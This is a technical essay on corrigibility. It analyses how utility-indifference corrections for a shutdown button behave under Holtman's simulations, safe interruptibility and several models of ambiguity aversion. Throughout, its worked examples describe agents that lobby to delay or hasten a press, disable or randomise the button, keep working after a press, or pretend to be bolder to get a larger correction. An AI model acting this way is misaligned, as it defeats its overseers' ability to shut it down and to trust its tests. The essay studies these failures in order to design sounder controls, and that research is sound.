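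The agent might also be unsure whether anyone has pressed the button. According to *Human Control*, it then maximises a mixture of its normal and shutdown utilities, weighted by how likely it thinks a press is. Suppose that carrying on is worth 7 under the normal utility and −5 under the shutdown utility, and that stopping is worth 0 under both. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance of a press, it values carrying on at 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−5) = 4.6, so it carries on. It would stop only if it thought the chance was more than about 58%. The correction doesn't change the agent's choice, because it adds the same amount to both options.

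An agent that is perfectly neutral before a press can still cause trouble afterward if it has false beliefs about how shutdown works. For example, if it wrongly believes that a press stops its machinery automatically, it will shut itself down and leave the machinery running.

Finally, a neutral agent will still tamper with the button if it expects some other benefit from doing so. Holtman let the simulated agent press or disable the button and varied how this affected production. The agent left the button alone when tampering reduced that time step's production by 1%, and either pressed or disabled it when tampering increased production by 1%. So an agent that wrongly thinks it can save electricity by unplugging the button will unplug it. Holtman suggests designing the button so that interfering with it takes a lot of resources, but this deters only an agent that knows how much it would take.

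### Presses that the agent considers certain or impossible

An agent may be unable to compute a correction from its own beliefs. If it is certain that somebody will press the button, calculating n means dividing zero by zero, a problem Armstrong warned about.

The problem came up all the time in Holtman's simulations, because the agent could often predict with certainty that the press would come in the next time step. Holtman adapted the correction from *Corrigibility* to the car factory and had the program use zero wherever a value was undefined. The agent then lobbied to delay the press. The running example shows why. Setting n to zero makes f zero too, so an agent that is certain of a press values its prospects at 0. If there is even a 1% chance that nobody will press the button, n is 7 again and the agent values its prospects at 7. It would therefore give up almost 7 units to get that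 1% chance. No other fixed number would solve the problem in general, because the right value of n depends on the agent's situation.

Holtman then tried calculating both expectations without assuming anything about the press. This worked better, but the calculation started one step before the press, so it counted that step's cars again. Nine petrol cars were worth 18 under the normal reward and −18 under the new one, which gave the agent an undeserved bonus of 36. Because the agent valued early rewards more than late ones, it lobbied for an earlier press whenever lobbying was effective enough.

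The final design starts the calculation when the button is pressed and compares two imagined futures, so it never needs the probability that the button would be left alone. It also makes the agent bet more sensibly when an arm presses the button after a lost bet. With the correction from *Corrigibility*, the agent took a double-or-nothing bet on its production even when its chance of winning was 30%. With the final design, it refused the bet at 30% and 40%.

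Proposition 16 of *Human Control* requires full support, meaning that every instruction has a positive probability whatever the agent does, which rules out certainty about the instruction. The other three conditions are that an agent pursuing n leaves the human able to judge when to shut it down, that the agent remains able to obey, and that shutting down is never harmful on average.

The proof also relies on a penalty for ignoring a shutdown instruction. The penalty must be more than twice the largest normal utility the agent could expect, divided by the probability that it receives an instruction and ignores it. If the agent expects at most 7, the penalty must exceed 14,000 when that probability is one in a thousand, and 14 million when it is one in a million. Even with a large enough penalty, the proposition guarantees obedience only in situations that have a positive probability. It also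 uses the same distribution for the agent's choices and for what really happens, so it does not guarantee that an agent with mistaken beliefs will be safe.

A related method, causal indifference, does not need full support. The agent considers what would happen if something outside its control set the instruction to "shut down" or "continue", and adds the expected utilities of the two cases. Both cases are well defined even if the agent is certain which instruction it will receive.

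### Neutrality that comes from a false belief

An agent can be neutral just because it is certain that nobody will ever press the button. If an uncorrected agent believes that q is zero whatever it does, it values its prospects at n and has no reason to disable the button.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's method of effective disbelief fixes the reward at a constant c whenever an event happens. The agent then acts as if it believed the event were impossible, without holding that false belief, but only if it cannot influence the event. If it can influence whether the button is pressed, its expected reward is (1 − q) × n + q × c, where q is the probability of a press and n is the expected reward without one. It will then interfere unless c equals n, whereas an agent that actually believes a press is impossible has no motive to interfere.

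*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies learning agents that an operator can interrupt by temporarily forcing them to take different actions. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as if it held the false belief that nobody will ever interrupt it again.

The paper gives an example in which a better-informed agent avoids interruption. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a place where it can earn 1 per step but an operator may interrupt it. Each reward counts half as much as the one before it, so staying is worth 1.8 and moving, without interruptions, is worth 2. If the chance of interruption is at least one half, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account then stays, while a safely interruptible one moves and earns less.

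Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates each action's value by assuming the agent will take the best available action next. This assumption does not change when an operator forces the agent to do something else, so Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent still explores enough. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates and the agent learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy-gradient methods have the same weakness as Sarsa, and that a simple change fixes such methods only in some cases.

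This kind of ignorance has an advantage over the standard correction, which leads an agent to build the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. An agent that overlooks the button has no reason to build the arm, because it still thinks the coin is fair and values its prospects at 5 either way.

But it may be impossible to keep a more capable agent ignorant. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be safely interruptible. They present this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* objects that the result depends on a "kind of blindness" that a generally intelligent agent probably would not have, because the learners involved either cannot conceive of being interrupted or are easy to modify so that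 they overlook it. The objection is strong for agents that can read. The language models in Schlatter's experiment found out about the coming shutdown from a written warning, and changing how they learned from past interruptions would not have hidden it from them.

In some cases, the agent should know that it will be interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the problem of scheduled interruptions, such as an operator stopping a robot for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist, but it should first put down whatever it is carrying, and it won't do that if it acts as though nobody will ever stop it.

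## What does an agent that plans for the worst case do with the correction?

An agent that judges every action by its worst case may seek or resist shutdown, even if its designers computed the correction from one of the agent's own beliefs. Such an agent has a set of beliefs instead of a single probability distribution, and it acts on whichever belief makes its prospects look worst. A correction that balances the two branches under one belief is usually wrong under the others.

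Designers may have good reasons to give an agent a belief set. Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI systems should use sets of probabilities because they may lack the information to settle on exact ones. But the agent then needs a rule for choosing when the best action depends on which distribution it uses.

### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the best-known rule its foundations. They start from another of Ellsberg's thought experiments. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People don't care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by saying that people know too little about the second urn to form a single distribution, so they consider a set of distributions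 and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the second urn might contain no red balls, a bet on red is worth nothing in the worst case, and the same goes for black.

Maxmin expected utility applies this reasoning to every choice. The agent computes each action's expected utility under every distribution in its belief set, then picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent ranks actions this way if and only if its preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are standard, and the other two matter for shutdown.

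The first is uncertainty aversion, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two actions to like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. A mixture can be better because it hedges. A bet on red or on black from the second urn is worth nothing in the worst case, but an even mixture of the two bets has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

The second is certainty-independence, a weaker version of the usual independence axiom. Under the usual axiom, if you prefer one action to another, you must still prefer it after mixing both with any third action. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has the same result in every state. Mixing with such an action can't hedge against anything, so it gives the agent no reason to reverse its preference.

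A shutdown button also creates a mixture, because the agent may end up in either the running branch or the shutdown branch.

### One correction, many beliefs

Suppose the agent in the running example knows only that its project's chance of success is somewhere between 0.4 and 1, so n lies between 4 and 10. Shutting down is worth 0 under every belief. The designers take 0.7 as their reference and set f = 7. For any known q, the agent's worst case is n = 4, and its prospects are worth

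(1 − q) × 4 + q × (0 + 7) = 4 + 3q.

The agent seeks shutdown, just as it would if it were certain that the project's chance of success was 0.4. This result and the later ones follow from the maxmin rule and the definitions in *Corrigibility*, but they are not published theorems.

Ambiguity about shutdown has the opposite effect. Suppose everyone agrees that n = 7, but the agent doesn't know how much damage a shutdown would do, so s could be anything from −6 to 0. The designers take s = −3 as their reference and set f = 7 + 3 = 10. The agent's prospects are now worth

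(1 − q) × 7 + q × (−6 + 10) = 7 − 3q,

so it resists shutdown.

If both branches are ambiguous, the effects work against each other. Let n range from 4 to 10 and s from −3 to 3, with every combination possible, and let f = 7. The worst case is n = 4 and s = −3, which makes each branch worth 4, so the agent is neutral. It is neutral only because its worst case happens to be 3 below the designers' reference in both branches. If s ranged only from −1 to 1, the agent's prospects would be worth 4 + 2q and it would seek shutdown again.

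Whether the agent has an incentive to seek or resist shutdown therefore depends on which branch it knows less about. If designers keep the shutdown procedure simple and test it thoroughly, most of the ambiguity will be about the agent's projects, and the agent will lean towards shutdown. An agent that does the same work every day and has never been shut down is more likely to resist, and even a slight suspicion that shutdown could go badly may be enough.

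Both kinds of agent fail by Thornley's definition. The agent that seeks shutdown would pass Thorstad's looser test, but his reason for loosening it, that a shutdown might avert a disaster, doesn't apply here. The agent expects at least 4 from its project and would get 0 from an uncorrected shutdown. It wants somebody to press the button because the correction gives it 7.

The strength of the incentive depends on the width of the belief set. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, describe worst-case choice as an extreme attitude that may look paranoid, since the player acts as if nature will choose the unknown values to hurt it. They soften this attitude by shrinking the range of possibilities towards a single value. If the agent's range for n shrinks by half, to between 5.5 and 8.5, its prospects are worth 5.5 + 1.5q and the incentive is also halved. The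 incentive disappears only when the agent considers just one value, n = 7.

The agent may not know q, the probability of a press, either. Suppose it thinks q is between 0.1 and 0.9, and its prospects are worth 4 + 3q. An agent that plans for the worst case assumes q is 0.1 and values its prospects at 4.3. It would give up as much as 1.2 for an arrangement that guaranteed q was at least 0.5, but nothing for one that only raised the upper limit.

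### Optimists and agents in between

An agent that judges each action by its best case has the opposite incentives. In the first example, its best case is n = 10, so its prospects are worth 10 − 3q and it resists shutdown.

Most people are neither complete pessimists nor complete optimists. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, cite basketball fans who rate young players by their "ceiling" and their "floor". The idea of considering both the best and worst cases dates back at least to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. In the modern version, the agent averages the lowest and highest expected utility over its belief set, with weight α on the lowest and 1 − α on the highest. Setting α = 1 gives maxmin expected utility, and α = 0 gives the pure optimist's rule (*Decision Making under Uncertainty*, 2020).

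| What is ambiguous | Correction | Worst case only | Best case only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (n from 4 to 10, s = 0) | 7 | 4 + 3q | 10 − 3q | 7 |
| Shutdown (n = 7, s from −6 to 0) | 10 | 7 − 3q | 7 + 3q | 7 |
| Both (n from 4 to 10, s from −3 to 3) | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

An agent that gives equal weight to the best and worst cases is neutral in all three examples, but only because the designers' reference values happen to lie halfway between the extremes. If the designers had thought the project had a 0.8 chance of success and set f = 8, the same agent would value its prospects in the first example at 7 + q.

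Bardier and colleagues also let an agent draw its best and worst cases from different sets of distributions. Suppose the lowest value of n in the worst-case set is 4 and the highest in the best-case set is 8. With f = 7 and equal weights, the agent's prospects are worth 6 + q, so it seeks shutdown.

The right correction therefore depends on the agent's attitude to ambiguity as well as its beliefs, and the two are hard to tell apart from its choices. *Relevance and Symmetry* (Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo, 2011) shows that the rate at which someone trades a gain in one event for a loss in another generally reflects both. An agent that would swap its project for a sure 6 might be a pure pessimist whose lowest n is 6, or its n might range from 4 to 10, with a weight of two thirds on the worst case.

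When only the running branch is ambiguous, the designers don't need to know which agent they have. Both agents are neutral if f = 6, because a shutdown then gives them a sure amount that they consider exactly as good as the project. By certainty-independence, mixing the project with this amount makes them neither better nor worse off. So if the value of shutdown is certain, making the two branches equally good for the agent is still enough for neutrality.

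### Correcting for the worst case

Designers who know that the agent uses the maxmin rule could compute the correction from worst-case values:

f = lowest n − lowest s.

In the first example, this gives f = 4, and the agent's prospects are worth 4 for every q. In the second, where shutdown is ambiguous, f = 7 + 6 = 13, and the prospects are worth 7 for every q. In the third, f = 4 + 3 = 7, the same correction as before.

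The method works whenever one belief in the set gives both the lowest n and the lowest s. That belief is then the worst at every q, so the agent acts as if it held only that belief, and the correction balances the branches under it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition of independent actions similarly requires one distribution in the set to be the worst for both actions.

The condition always holds if n and s can vary independently. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) calls such belief sets rectangular. If a rectangular set contains two distributions, it also contains every distribution that takes its probability of a press from one and its expectations about either branch from the other. The agent can therefore find the worst case in each branch separately and then combine them. If the worst-case correction has made the worst-case values of the two branches equal, the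 agent is neutral even when it doesn't know q.

Like the standard correction, this one lets the agent manage the news, but it gives the agent more reason to. An arm that presses the button whenever the project fails now raises the value of the agent's prospects from 4 to 10, rather than from 7 to 10 as under the standard correction.

### When no belief is worst for both branches

The worst-case correction fails if different beliefs are worst for the running and shutdown branches. Suppose the agent runs a machine and has two theories about it. If the machine is heavy, it produces a lot but stops badly, so n = 10 and s = 0. If it is light, it produces less but stops cleanly, so n = 4 and s = 6. The lowest n is 4 and the lowest s is 0, so the correction is 4.

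| Probability of a press | Value if heavy | Value if light | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The two branches are equal, since each is worth 4 on its own. But the agent would give up almost 3 units to move q from 0 or 1 to 0.5, because with an even chance of a press, its prospects are worth 7 whichever theory is true. It could get this protection against not knowing the true theory by tossing a coin and pressing the button on heads.

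Uncertainty aversion determines the direction of the failure. An uncertainty-averse agent that is indifferent between the running branch and the shutdown branch must like a mixture of them at least as much as either. So a maxmin agent with equal branches may give up utility to make a press less predictable, but never to make one certain. An optimist does the reverse. With f = 4, it values its prospects at 10 when q is 0 or 1 and at 7 when q is 0.5, so it would give up utility to make the press either certain or impossible.

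No other fixed correction solves the problem. When q is below 0.5, the agent's worst case is that the machine is light, and neutrality requires f = 4 − 6 = −2. When q is above 0.5, its worst case is that the machine is heavy, and neutrality requires f = 10. Designers who were sure q would stay below 0.5 could use −2, though the agent would then strongly prefer no press to a press that was certain to happen.

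Giving equal weight to the best and worst cases happens to work here because, with only two beliefs, it means averaging them, which gives 7 at every q. It stops working if the agent adds a third belief, that the machine produces 10 and also stops cleanly, with s = 6. The best case is then 10 at every q. The agent values its prospects at 7 when q is 0 or 1 and at 8.5 when q is 0.5, so it hedges again.

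Another option is to enlarge the belief set until it is rectangular. For the machine, this means adding the belief that n = 4 and s = 0. That belief makes the agent's prospects worth 4 at every q, which restores neutrality. But the agent now plans for a machine it had ruled out, one that both produces little and stops badly. When q is 0.5, it would accept a sure 5 in place of prospects worth 7 under both of its original theories.

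Epstein and Schneider found a similar drawback in Ellsberg's urn, which has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. They suppose the probability of blue is between one sixth and one half, and the person first learns whether the ball is green. A bet on "blue or green" has a known two-thirds chance of winning, while "red or green" has only a one-half chance in the worst case. After they enlarge the set of distributions to make it rectangular, the worst-case chance of "blue or green" falls to four ninths, so the person now prefers "red or green". The enlarged set includes a distribution in which red has a probability of five ninths, even though exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider conclude that rectangular sets suit many problems but not this one. The machine resembles the urn because the agent's knowledge is about how the two branches are related.

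### Does it matter when the randomness is resolved?

The agent's reason to hedge is open to an old objection. In 1961, the statistician Howard Raiffa argued that nobody needs to fear betting on an urn with an unknown mix of two colours, because tossing a coin to choose the colour guarantees an even chance of winning. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that the timing matters. Only a coin tossed after the ball is drawn removes the ambiguity completely, because if you toss it before the draw, you will know which colour you have bet on and again face unknown odds.

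A shutdown button is like a coin tossed before the draw, because the agent sees whether somebody has pressed it before finding out how the machine behaves. If the agent looks for the worst case after each result, it expects 4 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore values its prospects at 4 whatever q is, and has no reason to hedge.

Saito's model combines the two ways of calculating. The agent puts a weight w on the worst case for the plan as a whole and 1 − w on the average of the worst cases after each result of the coin. In the machine example at q = 0.5, this gives

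w × 7 + (1 − w) × 4 = 4 + 3w.

An agent with w = 1 follows Raiffa and would give up as much as 3 to hedge, and one with w = 0 would give up nothing. An agent with a negative w dislikes an uncertain press. People seem to vary in this too. Saito cites an experiment by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler in which 35 people liked randomisation after the draw. Of these, 6 also liked it before the draw, 17 were indifferent and 12 disliked it.

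*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) explains why someone might dislike randomizing. Suppose a person who knows little about Athens or Beijing tosses a coin to choose between a bet on the temperature in one and a bet on the temperature in the other. The bet is ambiguous whichever way the coin lands, and the person now has two cities to think about instead of one. In the paper's model, the agent can narrow its belief set before it chooses, but doing so takes effort.

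In this model, an agent can have reason to spend effort removing uncertainty about the button. In the earlier example, n ranges from 4 to 10, s ranges from −3 to 3 and f = 7, and a maxmin agent was neutral. Suppose the agent can spend 1 unit of effort to raise its lowest n by 2, and another unit to raise its lowest s by 2. If it is certain that nobody will press the button, it studies only the project and values its prospects at 6 − 1 = 5. If it is certain that somebody will, it studies only shutdown and again gets 5. If q is 0.5, effort spent on either branch has a 50% chance of being wasted, and the agent can do no better than 4. It would therefore spend up to 1 unit to settle whether somebody presses the button, with no preference for either outcome.

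Whether the hedge helps also depends on when the unknown facts are settled. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model a person who believes that nature settles part of the uncertainty before she moves and the rest afterwards. Randomising can protect her from the part already settled, because that part can't depend on how the coin lands. The machine is already either heavy or light when somebody presses the button, so on this view the agent is right to think that an even chance of a press protects it. This is unwelcome for designers because it gives a sensible agent a reason to tamper with the button.

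How people look at the problem affects what they choose. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, offered people a choice of a bet with a known 49% chance of winning, a bet on green or on yellow from an ambiguous urn, or a coin toss to choose between green and yellow. At first, 26% chose the coin. After a video explaining that the coin gives an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, 67% of viewers chose it. After a video pointing out that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed, 41% did. Among people who watched both videos, 55% did.

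Kuzmics and colleagues also describe a commitment problem. An ambiguity-averse person who tosses a coin before betting will want to toss it again as soon as it lands, because the bet they face is ambiguous again. The organisers of the experiment prevented this by placing the bet themselves. An agent that hedges over its shutdown button has the same problem if nobody presses the button. It is back in the running branch, which is worth 4 in the worst case, and if it can still influence a later press, it has a reason to make that press uncertain too. This tampering could continue for as long as the agent runs.

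### Planning for the worst utility function

An agent can also apply the worst-case rule to its goals. One proposal for a low-impact AI starts with a set of utility functions, any of which might be right. The designers scale each function so that the outcome of immediate shutdown has a utility of 0. The AI chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility across all the functions is highest. It acts only if it expects a utility of at least 0 under every function.

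This AI can still learn what people want. Suppose there are two utility functions and three possible outcomes. The first outcome is worth 5 under the first function and 0 under the second, and the second outcome has those values reversed. The third is a compromise worth 3 under both. With no further information, the AI chooses the compromise. Now suppose it will receive a signal that has a 75% chance of pointing to the right function, whichever that is. Following the signal has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either function, so the AI prefers it to the compromise. The AI can make this choice without assigning a probability to each function being the right one.

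The proposal becomes less reassuring when designers add a shutdown signal. To make the AI useful, they also let it pursue a main goal, which gets a small weight alongside the worst-case figure. If people are more likely to press the button when the main goal is wrong, a press gives the AI a reason to pursue that goal less. But the AI may not stop. Suppose that before the press, its work on the main goal lowered one of the other utility functions to −2, and it could bring the function back to 0 by working a little longer. Stopping now has a worst case of −2 and carrying on has a worst case of 0, so the AI carries on. It treats the press as a reason to repair the damage, and the programmers have to trust its judgement about the repair when they have already decided to switch it off.

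## Is there a correction that stays neutral whatever the attitude to ambiguity?

A single-number correction can make an agent neutral under every attitude to ambiguity only if the gap between n and s is the same under every belief the agent takes seriously. A correction that varies with the belief does better, but it can change how the agent shuts down, and it leaves an ambiguity-averse agent with a stronger motive to manage the news. The economists cited below do not discuss shutdown, so the calculations here apply their formulas to the correction term.

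### Smooth ambiguity aversion

The maxmin rule evaluates an action using only the worst belief. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a milder rule that uses all of them. The agent weights each probability distribution it considers by how likely it thinks that distribution is to be correct. It then computes an action's expected utility under each distribution, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and takes the weighted average.

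If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, the agent is averse to ambiguity: a below-average expected utility under one distribution lowers its valuation more than one equally far above average under another raises it. An earlier version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), gives the example of a manager who hears different forecasts from different experts. The manager might guess that one expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but would treat that guess more cautiously than a known 20% chance in a lottery.

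Suppose the agent in the example has two theories about its project, with n = 4 under one and n = 10 under the other. It gives them equal weight, s is 0 under both, and φ is the logarithm. Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, so the agent values the running branch at √(4 × 10) ≈ 6.32. An agent with a linear φ would value it at 7.

With the designers' correction of 7, the agent's prospects are worth 4 + 3q under the first theory and 10 − 3q under the second. The agent values them at their geometric mean, which rises from 6.32 at q = 0 to 7 at q = 1. It therefore seeks shutdown, though it gains only 0.68 from making a press certain, whereas a maxmin agent would gain 3. An agent that likes ambiguity has a convex φ and resists shutdown. If φ is the square, for example, it values the running branch at 7.62, which is more than the 7 it gets from shutdown.

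The obvious remedy is to set f to the certainty equivalent of the running branch, the sure amount the agent considers exactly as good as that branch. Here that amount is 6.32.

| Correction | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.32 | 6.84 | 7 |
| 6.32 | 6.32 | 6.49 | 6.32 |

The branches are now equal, but the agent would give up as much as 0.17 to make a press uncertain. It hedges as the maxmin agent did with its heavy or light machine, only less. No other fixed number works either. The square of the agent's valuation is

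(4 + (f − 4)q) × (10 + (f − 10)q),

and the q² term vanishes only if f is 4 or 10. With f = 4 the valuation falls as q rises, and with f = 10 it rises.

A correction that varies with q can make this agent neutral. It needs to be about 5.71 when a press is very unlikely, 6 when q is 0.5 and 6.32 when a press is certain. But the program that computes it needs q as an input, which the standard correction does not. Suppose the program uses 0.5 for q and sets the correction to 6, while the agent knows q is 0.9. The agent values its prospects at 6.09, and would gain 0.23 by bringing q down to 0.5.

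With a logarithmic φ, the correction can also change what the agent does after a press, which never happens with an expected-utility agent. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, an agent with this φ prefers a bet worth 0.18 under both of its theories to one worth 0.1 under one and 0.3 under the other. Adding 50 to all of these values makes it prefer the second bet, because it becomes less averse to ambiguity as it gets better off.

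The same thing can happen at shutdown. Suppose a careful procedure is worth 3.5 under both theories, and a quick one is worth 1 under one theory and 9 under the other. The agent values the quick procedure at 3, so it chooses the careful one. Adding a correction of 6 raises the value of the careful procedure to 9.5 and the quick one to √(7 × 15) ≈ 10.25, so the agent now chooses the quick one. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that, within the smooth model, adding a constant never changes a preference only if φ is linear or exponential.

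### When the agent doubts a single model

The exponential also appears in a rule that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001 for people who have one best guess about the world but don't fully trust it. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the rule as a game against nature. The agent chooses an action, and nature then picks the probability distribution that minimizes the agent's expected utility plus θ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far that distribution is from the agent's best guess. The added term discourages nature from moving far from the best guess. A high θ means that the agent trusts its best guess, and an infinite θ gives ordinary expected utility.

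Suppose the project yields a normal utility of 4 or 10, the agent's best guess is even odds, and θ = 3. Nature does best by raising the chance of 4 to 0.88, which lowers the expected utility to 4.72 and costs it 0.98. The agent therefore values the project at about 5.70. A formula gives the same answer directly:

−θ × ln(expected value of e^(−utility/θ)).

With f = 7, the value of the agent's prospects rises from 5.70 at q = 0 to 7 at q = 1, so it seeks shutdown. With f = 5.70, they are worth 5.70 at every q. One number is enough for this agent, because q enters the formula only as a weight in an ordinary average. The expected value inside the logarithm is

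(1 − q) × 0.150 + q × e^(−f/3),

which is a straight line in q. Setting f to 5.70 makes e^(−f/3) equal to 0.150 too, so the line is flat.

Nature's choices show the same thing. If the agent's best guess for q is 0.5 and f is 7, nature lowers the chance of a press to 0.39, because the agent is better off with a press. If f is 5.70, nature leaves the chance of a press at 0.5 and tampers only with the project.

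If the utility of shutdown is also uncertain, the designers can subtract shutdown's certainty equivalent from the project's. Suppose the shutdown utility is −3 or 3 at even odds. The agent values shutdown at −1.30 and the project at 5.70, so the correction is 5.70 + 1.30 = 7.

Strzalecki's result explains why the rule behaves well. Multiplier preferences belong to a broad family, which also includes maxmin expected utility. An agent in this family values an option by taking the minimum, over probability distributions, of expected utility plus a term that depends on the distribution. Strzalecki proves that multiplier preferences are exactly the members of this family that obey Savage's sure-thing principle. Ellsberg's subjects violated that principle, and so did the agent in the first section that tampered with its button despite having equal branches.

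Yet agents with multiplier preferences can still make Ellsberg's choices, because they doubt only the odds they have had to guess and treat a lottery with known odds as an expected-utility agent would. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to doubt its model of the button as well as its model of the project. Suppose instead that a coin the agent knows to be fair decides whether the button is pressed. With f = 5.70, the project's two results then become 4.85 and 7.85 on average, and the agent values its prospects at 5.99. It would give up as much as 0.29 to tie its shutdown button to such a coin. A smooth agent with the matching exponential φ would too, so an exponential attitude to ambiguity isn't enough by itself to ensure neutrality.

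The designers also have to know θ. If they assume θ is 3 and it is really 1, the agent values its project at 4.69 and seeks shutdown to get 5.70. If the agent trusts its model completely, it values the project at 7 and resists shutdown. Strzalecki suggests measuring θ by comparing what someone would accept in place of a bet with known odds and in place of the same bet with unknown odds. In the example, the difference is 7 − 5.70 = 1.30. But an agent that knew the purpose of the test could pretend to be bolder than it is to get a larger correction.

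### When the agent doubts several models

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues combine this rule with maxmin in their criterion for people who fear that all of their models are wrong. In the criterion's most convenient form, the agent calculates each model's value with the exponential formula and then takes the lowest. The formula protects against errors in each model, and taking the lowest value protects against choosing the wrong model. As θ grows, the fear of error disappears, leaving only maxmin.

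This agent may depart from an expected-utility ranking even when all its models share it. Suppose that under model A the project yields 4 or 10 at even odds, and under model B it yields exactly 7. Both models give n = 7 and s = 0, so with f = 7 the agent's expected utility is 7 under both for every q. With θ = 3, however, the agent values the running branch at 5.70 because of model A, while a press still gives it a sure 7. It therefore seeks shutdown, even though a press doesn't change its expected utility under any of its models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent using their criterion always follows an expected-utility ranking shared by all its models only if it uses plain maxmin.

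A correction of 5.70 would make this agent neutral, because model A is the worst for both branches. The machine that is either heavy (n = 10, s = 0) or light (n = 4, s = 6) is harder to correct for. With f = 4, each branch is again worth 4 to an agent that takes the lowest value. At q = 0.5, this agent faces even odds of 4 and 10 under either model, which it values at only 5.70 because it doubts that the odds of a press are really even. It therefore gains 1.70 from making the press uncertain, while a maxmin agent gains 3.

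In the same paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider less cautious ways of combining the models. The agent can take a weighted average of the models' values, with or without another exponential function to represent its aversion to choosing the wrong model. The table gives the value of the agent's prospects when f = 4 and the two models have equal weight.

| How the agent combines the two models | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
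|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the lower value | 4 | 5.70 | 4 |
| Averages with an exponential, also with θ = 3 | 5.70 | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Takes a plain average | 7 | 5.70 | 7 |

The cautious agent would give something up to make a press uncertain. An agent that takes a plain average would give up as much as 1.30 to have the press settled either way. If the agent is exactly as wary of choosing the wrong model as it is of errors within each one, the two exponentials merge into one and it is neutral at every q. The econometrician Gary Chamberlain suggested preferences of this kind for other reasons. For shutdown, the match must be exact, since any difference between the two kinds of wariness brings back a motive to tamper.

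### A separate correction for each belief

If the agent has belief P, with expectations n_P and s_P, its residual incentive is zero only if f = n_P − s_P. A single value of f can therefore remove the incentive under every belief only if n_P − s_P is the same for all of them. That happens if the unknown facts change the value of both branches by the same amount, or if the agent is unsure only about q.

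If n − s varies between beliefs, any single f will fail for some attitude to ambiguity. The agent might put nearly all its weight on one belief for which f is wrong, leaving a residual incentive close to the one that belief implies. For the machine, n − s is 10 if it is heavy and −2 if it is light, so any single f is wrong by at least 6 in one of the two cases.

The alternative is to let the correction differ from belief to belief:

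f_P = n_P − s_P.

The agent's expected utility is now n_P under every P, whatever q is. The machine is worth 10 if it is heavy and 4 if it is light, whether or not anyone presses the button. A maxmin agent values its prospects at 4, an optimist at 10, an agent that takes the average at 7, and one with a logarithmic φ at 6.32. None of these values changes with q, and the same holds for any rule that depends only on the list of expected utilities. Because uncertainty about the press doesn't change that list, the agent has no reason to hedge, even if it knows nothing about q.

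An agent that fears errors within its models needs a slightly different correction, because it doesn't judge a model by expected utility alone. The designers should use the exponential formula to value each branch under each model, and set that model's correction to the difference between the two values. In the example with models A and B, the correction is 5.70 under A and 7 under B. Formenti points out that the general form of this criterion separates the agent's fear of misspecification from its attitude to ambiguity about which model fits best. To compute the correction, the designers need to know the agent's fear of misspecification but not its attitude to ambiguity.

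### Who decides which belief is true?

If the agent receives its correction as an actual reward, someone must first find out which belief is true. Weighing the machine would be enough to choose between 10 and −2. But a belief may be only that a project has a 0.4 chance of success, and nobody can determine that chance from a project that was shut down halfway. Klibanoff and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to verify which distribution is right, and suggest using something people can check instead, such as which expert turned out to be best informed. In *Relevance and Symmetry*, Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo tie each distribution to the frequency of results in an infinite series of similar experiments, which no one can observe in full.

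Imperfect evidence can be enough if everyone agrees on how reliable it is. Suppose a scale identifies the machine correctly 90% of the time. Paying 11.5 when the scale reads "heavy" and −3.5 when it reads "light" gives an average of 10 if the machine is heavy and −2 if it is light. If the scale is right only 60% of the time, the payments must be 34 and −26 to give the same averages. As the evidence gets weaker, the payments grow in size without limit, and so does the agent's incentive to tamper with the scale.

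For the original project, which yields 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, a simpler method is to have somebody else finish the project after a press and credit the agent with the result. The agent then expects 4 if the chance of success is 0.4 and 10 if it is 1, so nobody has to know the chance. But people who press a shutdown button may not want the project finished. The method also relies on s being 0. If shutdown could go well or badly, subtracting its actual result from the credit would cancel the shutdown utility, and the agent would no longer care how it shut down.

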